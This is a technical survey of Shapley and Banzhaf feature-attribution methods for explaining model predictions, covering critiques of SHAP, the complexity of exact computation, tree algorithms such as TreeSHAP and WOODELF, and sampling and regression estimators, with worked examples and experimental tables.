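The error, if it is one, can be arbitrarily large. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, replace the two outputs for x₁ = 0 with 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α. The Shapley values are then 0 for the relevant input and α for the irrelevant one, and α can be as large as one likes. This result depends entirely on outputs for cases unlike the one being explained.

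### Is 0.25 the wrong answer?

The SHAP score of 0.25 for x₂ correctly answers a question about expected outputs. Learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output by 0.5 if x₁ is unknown and by nothing if x₁ is known, and 0.25 is the average of the two. The critics instead want a score to measure whether a feature helps to guarantee this prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* and its sequels therefore give a good reason not to read SHAP scores that way, though people probably do so quite often.

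*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* defends the stricter standard with Occam's razor. A sufficient set that contains irrelevant features is still sufficient without them, so there is no reason to include them. This is convincing for rules of the form "if these features have these values, the prediction follows", but it doesn't establish that an irrelevant feature should score zero when the score measures average effects. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that the smallest sufficient sets would be a better standard than minimal ones. It replies that most of its examples have only one abductive explanation, so both standards give the same result for them.

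Another possible objection is that the examples are artificial, with outputs chosen to make the scores fail. Marques-Silva and colleagues respond with a regression model whose output varies continuously. Its relevant input scores 0 and its irrelevant input scores 0.5, but this model is also artificial. The examples prove that such failures can happen, but not how common they are in models people use.

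The criticism also has less to do with the Shapley value than the titles of the 2023 papers imply. Banzhaf values for the two-input model are also 0 and 0.25. Leave-one-out scores x₁ at −0.25 and x₂ at 0, which matches their relevance, but it would miss relevant features that duplicate each other. By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues had attributed the flaws solely to the function u and proposed keeping the Shapley value but changing what it averages.

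### Scores built from sufficient subsets

nuSHAP sets u(S) to 1 if S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise, then calculates Shapley values. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so its score is always exactly zero, even when the scores are estimates. Checking a guarantee against every possible input is too slow for large models, so nuSHAP counts a set as sufficient if no input in a sample has the same values for those features and a different prediction. With a small sample, a set may pass this test only because the sample contains no counterexample.

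Huang and colleagues object that a yes-or-no test treats all insufficient sets alike. Their AxFi scores are based on adversarial examples, which here are inputs in which altering a minimal set of features changes the prediction. Each contrastive explanation covers some of these examples, and fixing any of its features rules them out. The value of a feature set S is the number of examples that fixing S rules out, divided by the number of contrastive explanations. They apply both the Shapley and the Banzhaf formulas to this value, and prove that a feature's score is above zero exactly when the feature is relevant.

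Averaging can again hide the difference between the all-of and any-of models, which subsets had shown. For the flagged email, D gets zero under all of these scores. nuSHAP and the Shapley version of AxFi both give A, B and C 1/3 each in both models. The Banzhaf version gives them 1/3 each in the all-of model and 1/4 each in the any-of model, so it does distinguish the models, but most readers could not interpret the difference.

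A simpler score, formal feature attribution, is the share of abductive explanations that contain the feature. Feature A gets 1 in the all-of model and 1/3 in the any-of model, so the score clearly distinguishes the two. A weighted version divides by the size of each explanation, and A then gets 1/3 in both. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) notes that relevance alone may be too weak to rank features because so many can be relevant. But it also shows that counting the sufficient sets that contain a given feature is intractable in general, even for decision trees.

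Both groups of experiments compared the top five features in each ranking using rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top places. With the settings used, two identical lists score 0.97, not 1.

| Rankings compared | Lowest dataset average | Highest dataset average |
|---|---|---|
| AxFi Shapley and AxFi Banzhaf | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| AxFi and SHAP | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| AxFi and SHAP, ignoring signs | 0.11 | 0.65 |
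| AxFi and weighted formal feature attribution | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| nuSHAP and SHAP | 0.00 | 0.84 |

The AxFi results cover ten datasets with 50 predictions each. Switching between the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas hardly affected the top features, but switching u from expected outputs to adversarial examples changed them a great deal.

For nuSHAP, the lowest average overlap came from images of handwritten digits, where two methods are unlikely to agree on the top five of 784 pixels, and the highest came from a dataset with four features. Marques-Silva and colleagues remark that the overlap is never 1, which follows from the 0.97 ceiling, and conclude that SHAP was misleading in almost all of their tests. That conclusion assumes that nuSHAP's ranking is correct. Low overlap can't establish this, because AxFi and weighted formal feature attribution also disagree with each other on several datasets,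 even though both start from logical guarantees.

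## What does an exact Shapley or Banzhaf value cost?

The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas use the value of u on every subset of the features, whichever output u records. With 20 features, leave-one-out takes 21 model evaluations, while exact Shapley or Banzhaf values take 1,048,576. At a thousand evaluations per second, computing the exact values takes about 17 minutes for a single prediction. With 30 features it takes 12 days, and with 40 it takes 35 years. Both formulas use the same table of values, so an analyst who has computed one set of values can get the other with little extra computation.

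There is no shortcut to exact scores if the analyst can only run the model and knows nothing about how it works. Every u(S) has a non-zero weight in every feature's score, so a change to one untested value would change all the scores. A cheaper exact method has to exploit the model's internal structure. (Estimates from a sample of subsets are much cheaper, and the next section covers them.)

### Scores that count solutions

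Knowing the model's parameters may not help either. Suppose a filter gives an email one point if it contains the word E and its other words satisfy some complicated rule. E adds one point only to subsets of the other words that satisfy the rule, so its Banzhaf value is the fraction of subsets that do. Anyone who can compute this value exactly can therefore count the rule's solutions by multiplying the value by the number of subsets.

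Computing an exact Banzhaf value can therefore be as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical rule. Problems at least this hard are called #P-hard. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them, and finding one would prove that P = NP, because if you can count a rule's solutions, you can tell whether it has any.

The Shapley value's efficiency property leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a filter outputs 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, each word occurs independently in half of all emails, and the analyst uses the marginal rule. Then u(∅) is the fraction of the 2^d possible emails that the filter flags. The Shapley values add up to u(N) − u(∅), so anyone who knows them can calculate how many emails the filter flags.

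Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) report in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for neural networks, citing Van den Broeck et al. (2021) and Huang and Marques-Silva (2024). This is a worst-case result, and some models have a structure that makes exact scores easy to compute.

If a model has no interactions among three or more features, a feature's Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal. Both are the average of its leave-one-out score and the score for adding it to an empty input. Computing them for 20 features takes 42 evaluations. The all-of and any-of models have a three-word interaction, so this shortcut would give A 12 points instead of its Shapley value of 8 or its Banzhaf value of 6.

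Nadel and Wettenstein also mention certain Boolean circuits that Arenas, Bertossi and Monet studied in 2021. In these circuits, the inputs to an "or" are never true together, and the inputs to an "and" share no features. If the features are independent, addition and multiplication are enough to compute the probability that the circuit outputs "true", without listing every combination of feature values.

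Exact values also take less computation in a product game, where u(S) is the product of one factor per feature and each factor depends only on whether its own feature is available. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) uses this structure for models that compare an input with every training example, one feature at a time, and multiply the similarities. Its algorithm takes time proportional to d² times the number of training examples, which is on the order of 400,000 steps for 20 features and 1,000 examples.

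### Is Banzhaf ever easier in theory?

Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* that both values are hard to compute in general. There is also reason to doubt that the Banzhaf value is often feasible to compute where the Shapley value is not. Averaging the weighted Banzhaf value over every probability p gives the Shapley value, as in the biased coin example. With d features, the weighted Banzhaf value is a polynomial in p of degree at most d − 1, so its values at d different probabilities determine the Shapley value.

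The ordinary Banzhaf value includes each feature with probability p = 1/2, but copying features can produce other probabilities. For example, if a word has two copies and counts as present when at least one of them is, it is present with probability 3/4. Neural networks can easily include such copies, so a fast exact Banzhaf algorithm for all neural networks would also give a fast exact Shapley algorithm, though the Shapley algorithm would be slower. This argument doesn't settle whether Banzhaf values are easier to compute than Shapley values for a class of models that can't include copies.

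### How TreeSHAP passes down a tree

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds or averages the numbers from many trees. The all-of model is an ensemble of two trees. The first tests for A, then B, then C, and gives 24 points if all three are present and 0 if any is missing. The second tests only for D.

Lundberg and others introduced TreeSHAP in 2018 to compute exact Shapley values for such models. In its best-known version, when a tree splits on a hidden feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. The values are exact for the u that this removal rule defines. The rule matches the marginal rule if the features are independent, and it needs no data beyond the counts stored in the tree. However, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, note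 that this version can explain two equivalent trees differently.

Suppose the training emails split evenly at every question. With all words hidden, the first tree gives 24 × 1/8 = 3 points, and revealing each word doubles the score. A therefore adds 3 points when B and C are hidden, 6 when one of them is available and 12 when both are. Its Shapley value is (3 + 6 + 12)/3 = 7, and its Banzhaf value is (3 + 6 + 6 + 12)/4 = 6.75. These differ from the earlier 8 and 6 only because the removal rule has changed.

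TreeSHAP gets the 7 without going through the subsets:

1. It starts at the root and works down towards every leaf, carrying a list with one entry for each possible number of available features among those tested so far.
2. At each new feature, it updates the list. If the feature is available, the subset grows by one and the weight becomes 0 when the input fails the test. If the feature is hidden, the size stays the same and the weight is multiplied by the branch's share of the training data.
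3. At the leaf, it takes each feature on the path in turn, undoes that feature's update, and applies the Shapley weights to the remaining list.

For A at the 24-point leaf, the list for B and C is 1/4 with neither available, 1 with one available (two subsets at 1/2 each) and 1 with both available. The Shapley weights for these sizes are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the weighted sum is 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 7/12. Making A available raises its factor by 1/2, from 1/2 to 1, so A's score at this leaf is 24 × 1/2 × 7/12 = 7.

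The Shapley weights depend on how many features are available, so the algorithm has to keep a separate number for each size, but the Banzhaf weights are all equal, so it needs only one number. B and C each contribute a factor of 1 when available and 1/2 when hidden, for an average of 3/4. Since the coin tosses for B and C are independent, we can multiply the two averages to get 9/16. A's Banzhaf value is therefore 24 × 1/2 × 9/16 = 6.75.

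Both calculations leave out D because the first tree never tests it. Adding a feature that has no effect leaves the other features' Shapley and Banzhaf values unchanged. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) points out that some other probabilistic values lack this property, so tree algorithms for them need a different approach.

### The running times

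Let T be the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, D the greatest depth and n the number of features (written d elsewhere). At each leaf, TreeSHAP undoes up to D updates to a list of about D numbers, so its running time has a factor of D². Replacing the list with a single number reduces that factor to D.

Karczmarz and colleagues group leaves to cut the number of steps by another factor of D. When many leaves lie below the same question, their algorithm adds up the leaves' records and undoes that question's feature once for the whole group. The step counts below omit constant factors and are for 100 trees, each with 256 leaves and depth 8.

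| Algorithm | Running time | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, Shapley | O(TLD² + n) | 1,638,400 + n |
| Karczmarz and colleagues, Shapley | O(TLD + n) | 204,800 + n |
| Karczmarz and colleagues, Banzhaf | O(TL + n) | 25,600 + n |

An ensemble of this size has 25,600 leaves, and the running time of any algorithm that reads every leaf must grow at least as fast as that of the Banzhaf algorithm. A single prediction takes up to 800 steps, eight in each of 100 trees. By this rough count, computing exact Banzhaf values for every feature takes about as much computation as 32 predictions, and TreeSHAP takes about as much as 2,048. Leave-one-out takes 21 predictions for 20 features, so on trees it saves little computation compared with Banzhaf.

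The Banzhaf speed advantage depends on the removal rule. Another version of TreeSHAP, which uses the marginal rule with R rows of data, takes O(TRL + n) time. Karczmarz and colleagues say that it can also compute Banzhaf values within that time.

### Testing Banzhaf against Shapley

Karczmarz and colleagues timed the computation of Shapley and Banzhaf values on four datasets, covering Boston house prices (13 columns), the NHANES health survey (79), interest in health insurance (14) and flight delays (647). For each dataset they trained an XGBoost ensemble of fairly shallow trees, with 100 rounds of training for Boston and 250 for the others, and a single scikit-learn tree that was usually much deeper. They ran one Banzhaf program and three Shapley programs on a single processor thread. Their text is inconsistent with their table about which Shapley program was faster on shallow trees, so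 the comparison below uses the fastest Shapley time in each row of the table.

| Dataset and model | Rows | Depth setting | Banzhaf | Fastest Shapley | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, ensemble | 506 | 6 | 0.48 s | 0.56 s | 1.2 |
| NHANES, ensemble | 8,023 | 4 | 50 s | 1 min 28 s | 1.8 |
| Insurance, ensemble | 304,887 | 4 | 24 s | 35 s | 1.5 |
| Flights, ensemble | 1,543,718 | 10 | 13 min 18 s | 48 min 8 s | 3.6 |
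| Boston, single tree | 506 | 10 | 0.41 s | 0.41 s | 1.0 |
| NHANES, single tree | 8,023 | 40 | 3.6 s | 35 s | 9.8 |
| Insurance, single tree | 304,887 | 60 | 4 min 55 s | 23 min 18 s | 4.7 |
| Flights, single tree | 1,543,718 | 100 | 14 min 28 s | 5 h 9 min | 21.4 |

For the ensembles, which are closer to what people usually explain with SHAP, computing Banzhaf values was between 1.2 and 3.6 times faster than computing Shapley values. Only for the deeper trees did the speed-up approach or exceed the order of magnitude that Karczmarz and colleagues describe.

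They also measured rounding errors, using an artificial tree in which only the first question affects the output, so every other feature should score exactly zero. The Shapley errors grew exponentially with depth and swamped the results at a depth of about 50, while the Banzhaf errors stayed negligible. The problem also appeared in a realistic model, the NHANES ensemble. Its trees have a depth of only 4, yet different Shapley programs ordered the top ten features differently. The likely cause is that undoing updates to the list involves repeated subtraction, which magnifies small errors.

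### Do the two scores agree?

To compare the rankings, Karczmarz and colleagues counted how many swaps it takes to turn the Shapley order of the top features into the Banzhaf order. The averages over individual predictions were:

| Dataset and model | Top 3 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, ensemble | 0.02 | 1.05 | – |
| NHANES, ensemble | 0.01 | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| Insurance, ensemble | 0.02 | 0.73 | – |
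| Flights, ensemble | 0.23 | 3.08 | 8.63 |
| Boston, single tree | 0.08 | 1.73 | – |
| NHANES, single tree | 0.33 | 4.33 | 11.62 |
| Insurance, single tree | 1.10 | 6.79 | – |
| Flights, single tree | 0.84 | 6.39 | 14.11 |

Agreement was very good for three of the four ensembles but poor for the deep trees. The top-ten orders for the insurance tree were hardly more alike than random orders would be, since undoing a random shuffle of ten features takes about 7.1 swaps on average.

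Karczmarz and colleagues had hypothesised that Shapley and Banzhaf values would order features identically. They suggest that rounding errors in the Shapley values explain the cases where the orders differed, and they show a prediction from the insurance tree for which two Shapley programs give very different results. Rounding is probably not the whole explanation, because they also report that their Shapley programs differed from the SHAP package by less than 1% on average. Deep trees can create interactions among many features, which should make Shapley and Banzhaf values differ even with perfect arithmetic. Repeating the test with a numerically stable Shapley algorithm would help separate the two causes.

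The scores agreed better on global importance, which is the average absolute score over a dataset. The top features had the same order for the Boston, NHANES and insurance ensembles, with small differences for flights. Karczmarz and colleagues prove that the averages are equal in an idealised case where all combinations of yes-or-no features are equally common and each feature always pushes the output in the same direction. The proof covers any weighting of the marginal contributions, including leave-one-out. If coin tosses decided which words an email contained, A's average absolute score would be 3 in both filters under all three rules.

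This result is weak evidence about individual explanations. For an all-of email containing every word, A scores 7 under Shapley, 6.75 under Banzhaf and 12 under leave-one-out, although the averages over all emails are equal. The abstract of the conference version, *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value* (Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues, 2022), describes the two values as "providing similar feature attributions". The 2021 abstract had "essentially the same explanations", which fits the evidence less well.

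### Has the speed gap closed?

Several later algorithms also remove one factor of D from TreeSHAP's running time. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) does so by representing the list as a polynomial, and it uses no more memory than TreeSHAP. But rounding can ruin its results. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) found that Linear TreeShap's errors were up to 10^15 times larger than those of the paper's own Shapley algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. FastTreeSHAP v2 instead precomputes a table whose size grows with 2^D, which is practical only for shallow trees.

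Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, computes both values. It describes each leaf by the features that must be available and the features that must be hidden for the prediction to end there. If a leaf worth w points requires a features to be available and b to be hidden, then each feature in the first group gets

w / [a × C(a + b, a)]

towards its Shapley value, and each feature in the second group gets −w / [b × C(a + b, b)]. The Banzhaf shares are w / 2^(a+b−1), with a minus sign for the second group. Under the deletion rule, a tree for the any-of model that asks about A, then B, then C has three leaves worth 24 points, and A's scores are:

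| Condition for reaching the leaf | A's Shapley share | A's Banzhaf share |
|---|---|---|
| A available | 24 | 24 |
| A hidden, B available | −12 | −12 |
| A and B hidden, C available | −4 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

In WOODELF, the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas take about the same amount of work, so Banzhaf has no real speed advantage. To use the marginal rule with a large dataset, WOODELF groups rows that pass and fail the same tests along a path and does the calculation once per group. Nadel and Wettenstein tested it on network-intrusion data with an ensemble of 100 trees of depth 6. Explaining about 3 million rows against a background of 4.9 million took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. The best earlier method took 44 minutes, and they estimate that the SHAP package would take eight years.

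WOODELF scales poorly with tree depth D because part of its preparation grows with 3^D, which is 729 at depth 6 and about 3.5 billion at depth 20. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) adapts the method to deeper trees.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP narrows the gap further by calculating Shapley values from weighted Banzhaf values. In the all-of tree with half of the training emails going each way, A's weighted Banzhaf value is 3(1 + p)². At p = 1/2 this is the ordinary Banzhaf value of 6.75, and its average over all p is the Shapley value of 7. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which averages a smooth function using a few chosen points, needs only two values of p here. The formula gives 4.40 at p = 0.211 and 9.60 at p = 0.789, and the average of these is 7.

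An exact answer needs half as many points as there are different features on the longest path, rounded up. A tree of depth 8 needs at most four. Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight, and find that this is as accurate as single-precision arithmetic allows, even for very deep trees. In practice, their algorithm therefore takes time proportional to the size of the ensemble, as the Banzhaf algorithm does. It is also more numerically stable than TreeSHAP, which weakens the other main argument for using Banzhaf values on trees.

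On 12 XGBoost models, it ran 1.06 to 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on ordinary processors. Wettenstein and colleagues have merged this version into XGBoost for the release after 3.2.0. The SHAP package calls XGBoost's own code for XGBoost models, which means many users will get the faster algorithm without changing their code.

Running time therefore now grows with depth at the same rate for Shapley and Banzhaf values, although Banzhaf should still be faster by a constant factor. It needs the calculation at one value of p instead of eight, but the speedup is probably less than eightfold because processors can handle several values at once. Speed is now a weak reason to prefer Banzhaf for tree ensembles, unless the trees are very large or the software is old.

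## How many model evaluations does a good estimate need?

Many models are not tree ensembles, and often an analyst can only run them, not inspect their internals. The practical approach is then to evaluate a sample of the subsets and estimate the scores from the results. This works like an opinion poll because Shapley and Banzhaf values are averages. The accuracy depends on how many numbers are sampled and how much they vary, and hardly at all on how many subsets exist.

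The standard method for Shapley values, which Castro, Gómez and Tejada described in 2009, samples orders:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start with everything hidden, make the features available one at a time in that order, and evaluate the model after each step.
3. Credit each feature with the change in value when it arrives.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average each feature's credits.

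With the order D, B, A, C, the all-of model's score rises from 0 to 7, stays at 7 for two steps and then rises to 31. D gets 7, B and A get 0, and C gets 24. The credits from any order add up to 31, so the estimates satisfy efficiency after a single order. Most of them are still far from the Shapley values, which are 8 for A, B and C and 7 for D, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

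Each order takes d − 1 new evaluations, since the empty and full inputs need evaluating only once. D's estimate is exact from the first order. A gets 24 in a third of the orders and 0 in the others, so after M orders its estimate has a standard error of 11.3/√M. Telling A's 8 from D's 7 takes a standard error of about 0.5, which requires 512 orders and 1,538 evaluations. The exact values for this email take only 16 evaluations, one for each subset. But if the email also contained 96 words that don't affect the filter's output, 512 orders would still be enough. They would take about 51,000 evaluations, compared with 2^100 for the exact values.

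A simple improvement is to run each order backwards as well. The reverse of D, B, A, C gives the 24 points to B, so averaging the two orders gives B and C 12 each and A nothing. A word gets 12 if it comes first or last among A, B and C, and 0 if it comes in the middle. This halves the variance compared with two unrelated orders, so 256 orders are enough to tell 8 from 7. If features interact at most in pairs, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, because each member of a pair comes second exactly once.

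### One sample for every feature

Simple sampling estimates the Banzhaf value of one feature at a time. It includes each of the other features with probability one half, evaluates the model on the resulting subset with and without the chosen feature, and records the difference. Each pair of evaluations contributes to only one feature's score.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, avoid this waste with an estimator they call maximum sample reuse. The analyst draws one set of random subsets, evaluates each once, and uses the same results to estimate every feature's score. The estimate for a feature is the mean value of the subsets that contain it minus the mean value of those that don't. Suppose the draws for the all-of model are ABC, AD, BC and D, with values 24, 7, 0 and 7.

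| Word | Mean with the word | Mean without it | Estimate | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15.5 | 3.5 | 12 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 12 | −5 | 7 |

Four evaluations have updated all four scores, but D's score has the wrong sign. D adds 7 points to every email, which simple sampling would show immediately. Sample reuse instead compares different emails, and one of the two without D happened to contain the whole phrase. The estimates improve with more subsets, but each feature's estimate includes noise from all the other features.

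Wang and Jia assume that all values of u lie between 0 and 1, and calculate how many evaluations are enough to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. Leaving out constant factors, their bounds are:

| Method | To limit the largest error in any score | To limit the root of the summed squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sampling | (d/ε²) × log(d/δ) | (d²/ε²) × log(d/δ) |
| Sample reuse | (1/ε²) × log(d/δ) | (d/ε²) × log(d/δ) |

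Sample reuse reduces the bound by a factor of d in both columns. With reuse, the bound for the largest error grows only logarithmically with the number of features. At δ = 0.05, going from 20 features to 2,000 less than doubles it, while halving ε quadruples it. Wang and Jia also prove that every Banzhaf estimator needs at least on the order of 1/ε evaluations to limit the largest error, so it may be possible to improve on the 1/ε² growth. The argument behind the first row gives the same bounds for estimating Shapley values by sampling orders.

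### Why Shapley resists the same trick

Sample reuse relies on the Banzhaf value's equal weights. In the spam email, the Shapley value gives the value of ABC a weight of 1/12 in the score for A, which ABC contains, and −1/4 in the score for D, which it does not. Wang and Jia prove that no way of drawing subsets turns the Shapley value into a difference between two plain averages, and that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue for which this is possible.

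An analyst can still reuse subsets by multiplying each subset's value by its Shapley weight and dividing by the probability of drawing that subset. The four draws above then give estimates of 8 for A, 3.3 each for B and C, and −14.7 for D. A's estimate is exactly right, but only by luck. D's is worse than before because the 24 points from ABC are now subtracted with three times the weight of most other values. With many features and coin-flip subsets, some multipliers become enormous, and Wang and Jia warn that the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

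Two estimators, stratified SVARM and OFA ("one sample fits all"), solve the problem of unequal weights by keeping a separate average for each subset size. This works because subsets of the same size on the same side of the comparison have equal weights. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), OFA's guarantee for Shapley values requires a number of evaluations that grows as d log d. The number required for Banzhaf with sample reuse grows at the same rate when the target is the summed squared error, so this bound gives Banzhaf no clear advantage. These rates are a poor guide to the errors at a realistic budget, as the experiments below show.

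### Fitting scores instead of averaging

Regression can remove most of the noise in D's estimate. To estimate Shapley and Banzhaf values, we can fit the same additive models that give the exact values, but to a sample of subsets instead of all 2^d. The regression fits all the features together, so if other words gave an email its high score, it can attribute the points to those words instead of to D.

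KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, does this for Shapley values:

1. Evaluate the empty input and the full input.
2. Draw random subsets of the features, favouring the smallest and largest sizes as the Shapley kernel does, and evaluate them.
3. Find the scores bᵢ that best predict the sampled values, while requiring them to add up to u(N) − u(∅).

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which changes the second step. A subset's leverage score measures how unusual its row is in the regression, and so how strongly the fit depends on that observation. Drawing subsets in proportion to these scores gives every subset size the same chance. With 100 features, about 20% of KernelSHAP's draws have either 1 or 99 features available, compared with 2% of Leverage SHAP's. Musco and Witter prove that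 a number of evaluations nearly proportional to d is enough to solve the regression accurately.

Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, do the same for Banzhaf values. They code each feature as +1/2 if it is present and −1/2 if it is hidden, and fit the scores by ordinary least squares. All subsets have the same leverage here, so coin flips are already the right way to draw them. The method also evaluates the complement of each subset, meaning the subset of all the features that the first one leaves out. With probability 1 − δ, and on the order of

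d log(d/δ) + d/(δε)

evaluations, the sum of the squared errors is at most εγ times the sum of the squared Banzhaf values. The factor γ divides what the additive fit misses by what it captures. If it is zero, the estimates are exact once the sampled subsets are varied enough to tell the features apart.

The guarantee looks weak because γ had a median of around 100 in the experiments, but the spam filters suggest that the guarantee is pessimistic. γ is about 2 for the all-of model and 16 for the any-of model, although they have the same Banzhaf values. The fit has no constant term, so the any-of model's higher average output counts as error. When the analyst evaluates each subset along with its complement, however, only the difference between the two outputs affects the fit, so any constant cancels out and the same draws would give identical estimates for both models.

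Liu, Witter and colleagues compared the three Banzhaf estimators on tree-based models, where they could calculate the exact values. The table shows the median relative squared error over 50 runs, each with 20 evaluations per feature. Relative squared error is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact values, so 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 10%.

| Dataset | Features | Simple sampling | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
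|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult (income) | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| NHANES (health) | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | below 0.0001 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD (malware) | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

Sample reuse did worst on all eight datasets in the study despite its better bound, presumably because the models were close to additive. If a model simply adds up its features' effects, simple sampling has no error, because each feature's marginal contribution is the same every time. On such a model, the expected relative squared error of sample reuse with m evaluations is about (d − 1)/m, whatever the effects are. At 20 evaluations per feature, this is between 0.044 and 0.050 for these datasets, close to the medians in the table.

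Sample reuse does better when strong interactions make the marginal contributions vary a lot. In the all-of model, its expected total squared error is about 40% of simple sampling's for the same number of evaluations. In a test with ten data points, where u was the accuracy of a model trained on a subset of them, Wang and Jia found that it converged much faster than simple sampling. The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible, but regression is the safer choice for explaining predictions. Kernel Banzhaf also recovered the order of the most important features best on the larger datasets.

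### Correcting a proxy model

An additive fit can't represent interactions, and these cause the remaining error. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* replaces it with any function whose exact scores are easy to compute. The method relies on the additivity axiom, under which the scores of u are the scores of a proxy function f plus the scores of the remainder, u − f:

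1. Draw m subsets, evaluate them, and divide them into ten groups.
2. For each group, train a proxy f to predict u from the other nine.
3. Compute the exact scores of f. For a proxy made of decision trees, this takes no further evaluations of the original model.
4. Use the subsets in the group that f has not seen to estimate the scores of u − f by reweighted sampling, and add them to the scores of f.
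5. Average the results over the ten groups.

A decision tree that splits on all four words can reproduce the all-of model, so a well-trained tree needs no correction. If the proxy is wrong, the correction keeps the final estimate unbiased, and a proxy that is nearly right leaves only small residuals to sample. With k groups, k²d/(εδ) evaluations are enough to keep the sum of the squared errors below ε times a weighted measure of the worst proxy's squared error.

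Training the proxy and correcting its estimates on the same subsets is faster, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. With trees, it also made the error about 1.8 times larger in typical cases. For Shapley values with an additive proxy, reusing the subsets makes the correction zero, and the method is the same as Leverage SHAP.

The paper tested Shapley estimators on eight datasets with 40 evaluations per feature. The last column below is the square root of the mean relative squared error, a rough guide to the typical percentage error.

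| Method | Mean relative squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders (Permutation SHAP) | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Additive proxy with correction | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Tree proxy with correction | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

These errors are small enough for many purposes, even with the oldest method. For 20 features, the budget is only 800 evaluations. But the averages hide large differences between datasets. Compared with Leverage SHAP, the tree proxy reduced the error by a factor of 31 on the Adult dataset and about 280 on NHANES, but it was slightly worse on house prices. The models for datasets with 30 or more features were random forests, which tree proxies should imitate easily. The Adult result is better evidence for the tree proxy because that model was a neural network.

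Tree proxies also need enough training data. With only a few evaluations per feature, the corrected tree proxy was less accurate than KernelSHAP.

### Why a subset and its complement work well together

Researchers had known for years that evaluating subsets in complementary pairs improves Shapley estimates. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. They split u into an odd part and an even part:

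- u_odd(S) = [u(S) − u(N \ S)] / 2
- u_even(S) = [u(S) + u(N \ S)] / 2

The odd part changes sign when S is swapped for its complement, and the even part stays the same. Shapley and Banzhaf values depend only on the odd part. The all-of and any-of spam filters have exactly the same odd part. ABC and D score 24 and 7 in both filters. AB and CD score 0 and 7 in one and 24 and 31 in the other, but the difference is −7 in both. The filters differ only in the even part, so they have the same Shapley and Banzhaf values.

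Fumagalli and colleagues prove that with complementary pairs, the regression fits the odd and even parts separately, so the even part no longer affects the scores. An additive fit to complementary pairs then gives the same Shapley estimates as a fit that also includes a term for every pair of features. In general, the fit gets the benefit of even-order interaction terms without including them. Running an order backwards also works, because the subsets along the reversed order are the complements of those along the original.

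Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses this to model interactions more cheaply. It describes u with Fourier terms. The term for a group T is +1 if S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Terms for groups of odd size belong to the odd part, so OddSHAP can ignore all the others. There are still too many to fit, since 101 features have 166,650 groups of three, so it proceeds in stages:

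1. Evaluate subsets in complementary pairs.
2. Train an ensemble of decision trees on the results, and read off the odd-sized groups with the largest terms.
3. Fit a regression with one term per feature and one for each of these groups, keeping about ten evaluations for every term.
4. Report the exact Shapley values of the fitted function.

With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, it skips the regression and reports the Shapley values of the tree ensemble.

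Fumagalli and colleagues explained 30 predictions for each of eight models, with about 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives each mean squared error as a multiple of OddSHAP's, so a number below 1 means a smaller error than OddSHAP's.

| Model (number of features) | Reweighted sample reuse | Sampling orders | Leverage SHAP | Tree proxy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews (14) | 16 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
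| Vision transformer, photographs (16) | 9 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Cancer, tree ensemble (30) | 5,200 | 26 | 7.6 | 71 |
| NHANES, tree ensemble (79) | 810 | 60 | 11 | 4.1 |
| Communities and Crime, tree ensemble (101) | 280 | 21 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank of the eleven methods in the study. The corrected tree proxy did slightly better on the two neural networks, which had few features. The first column confirms that reweighted sample reuse estimates Shapley values poorly, especially with many features.

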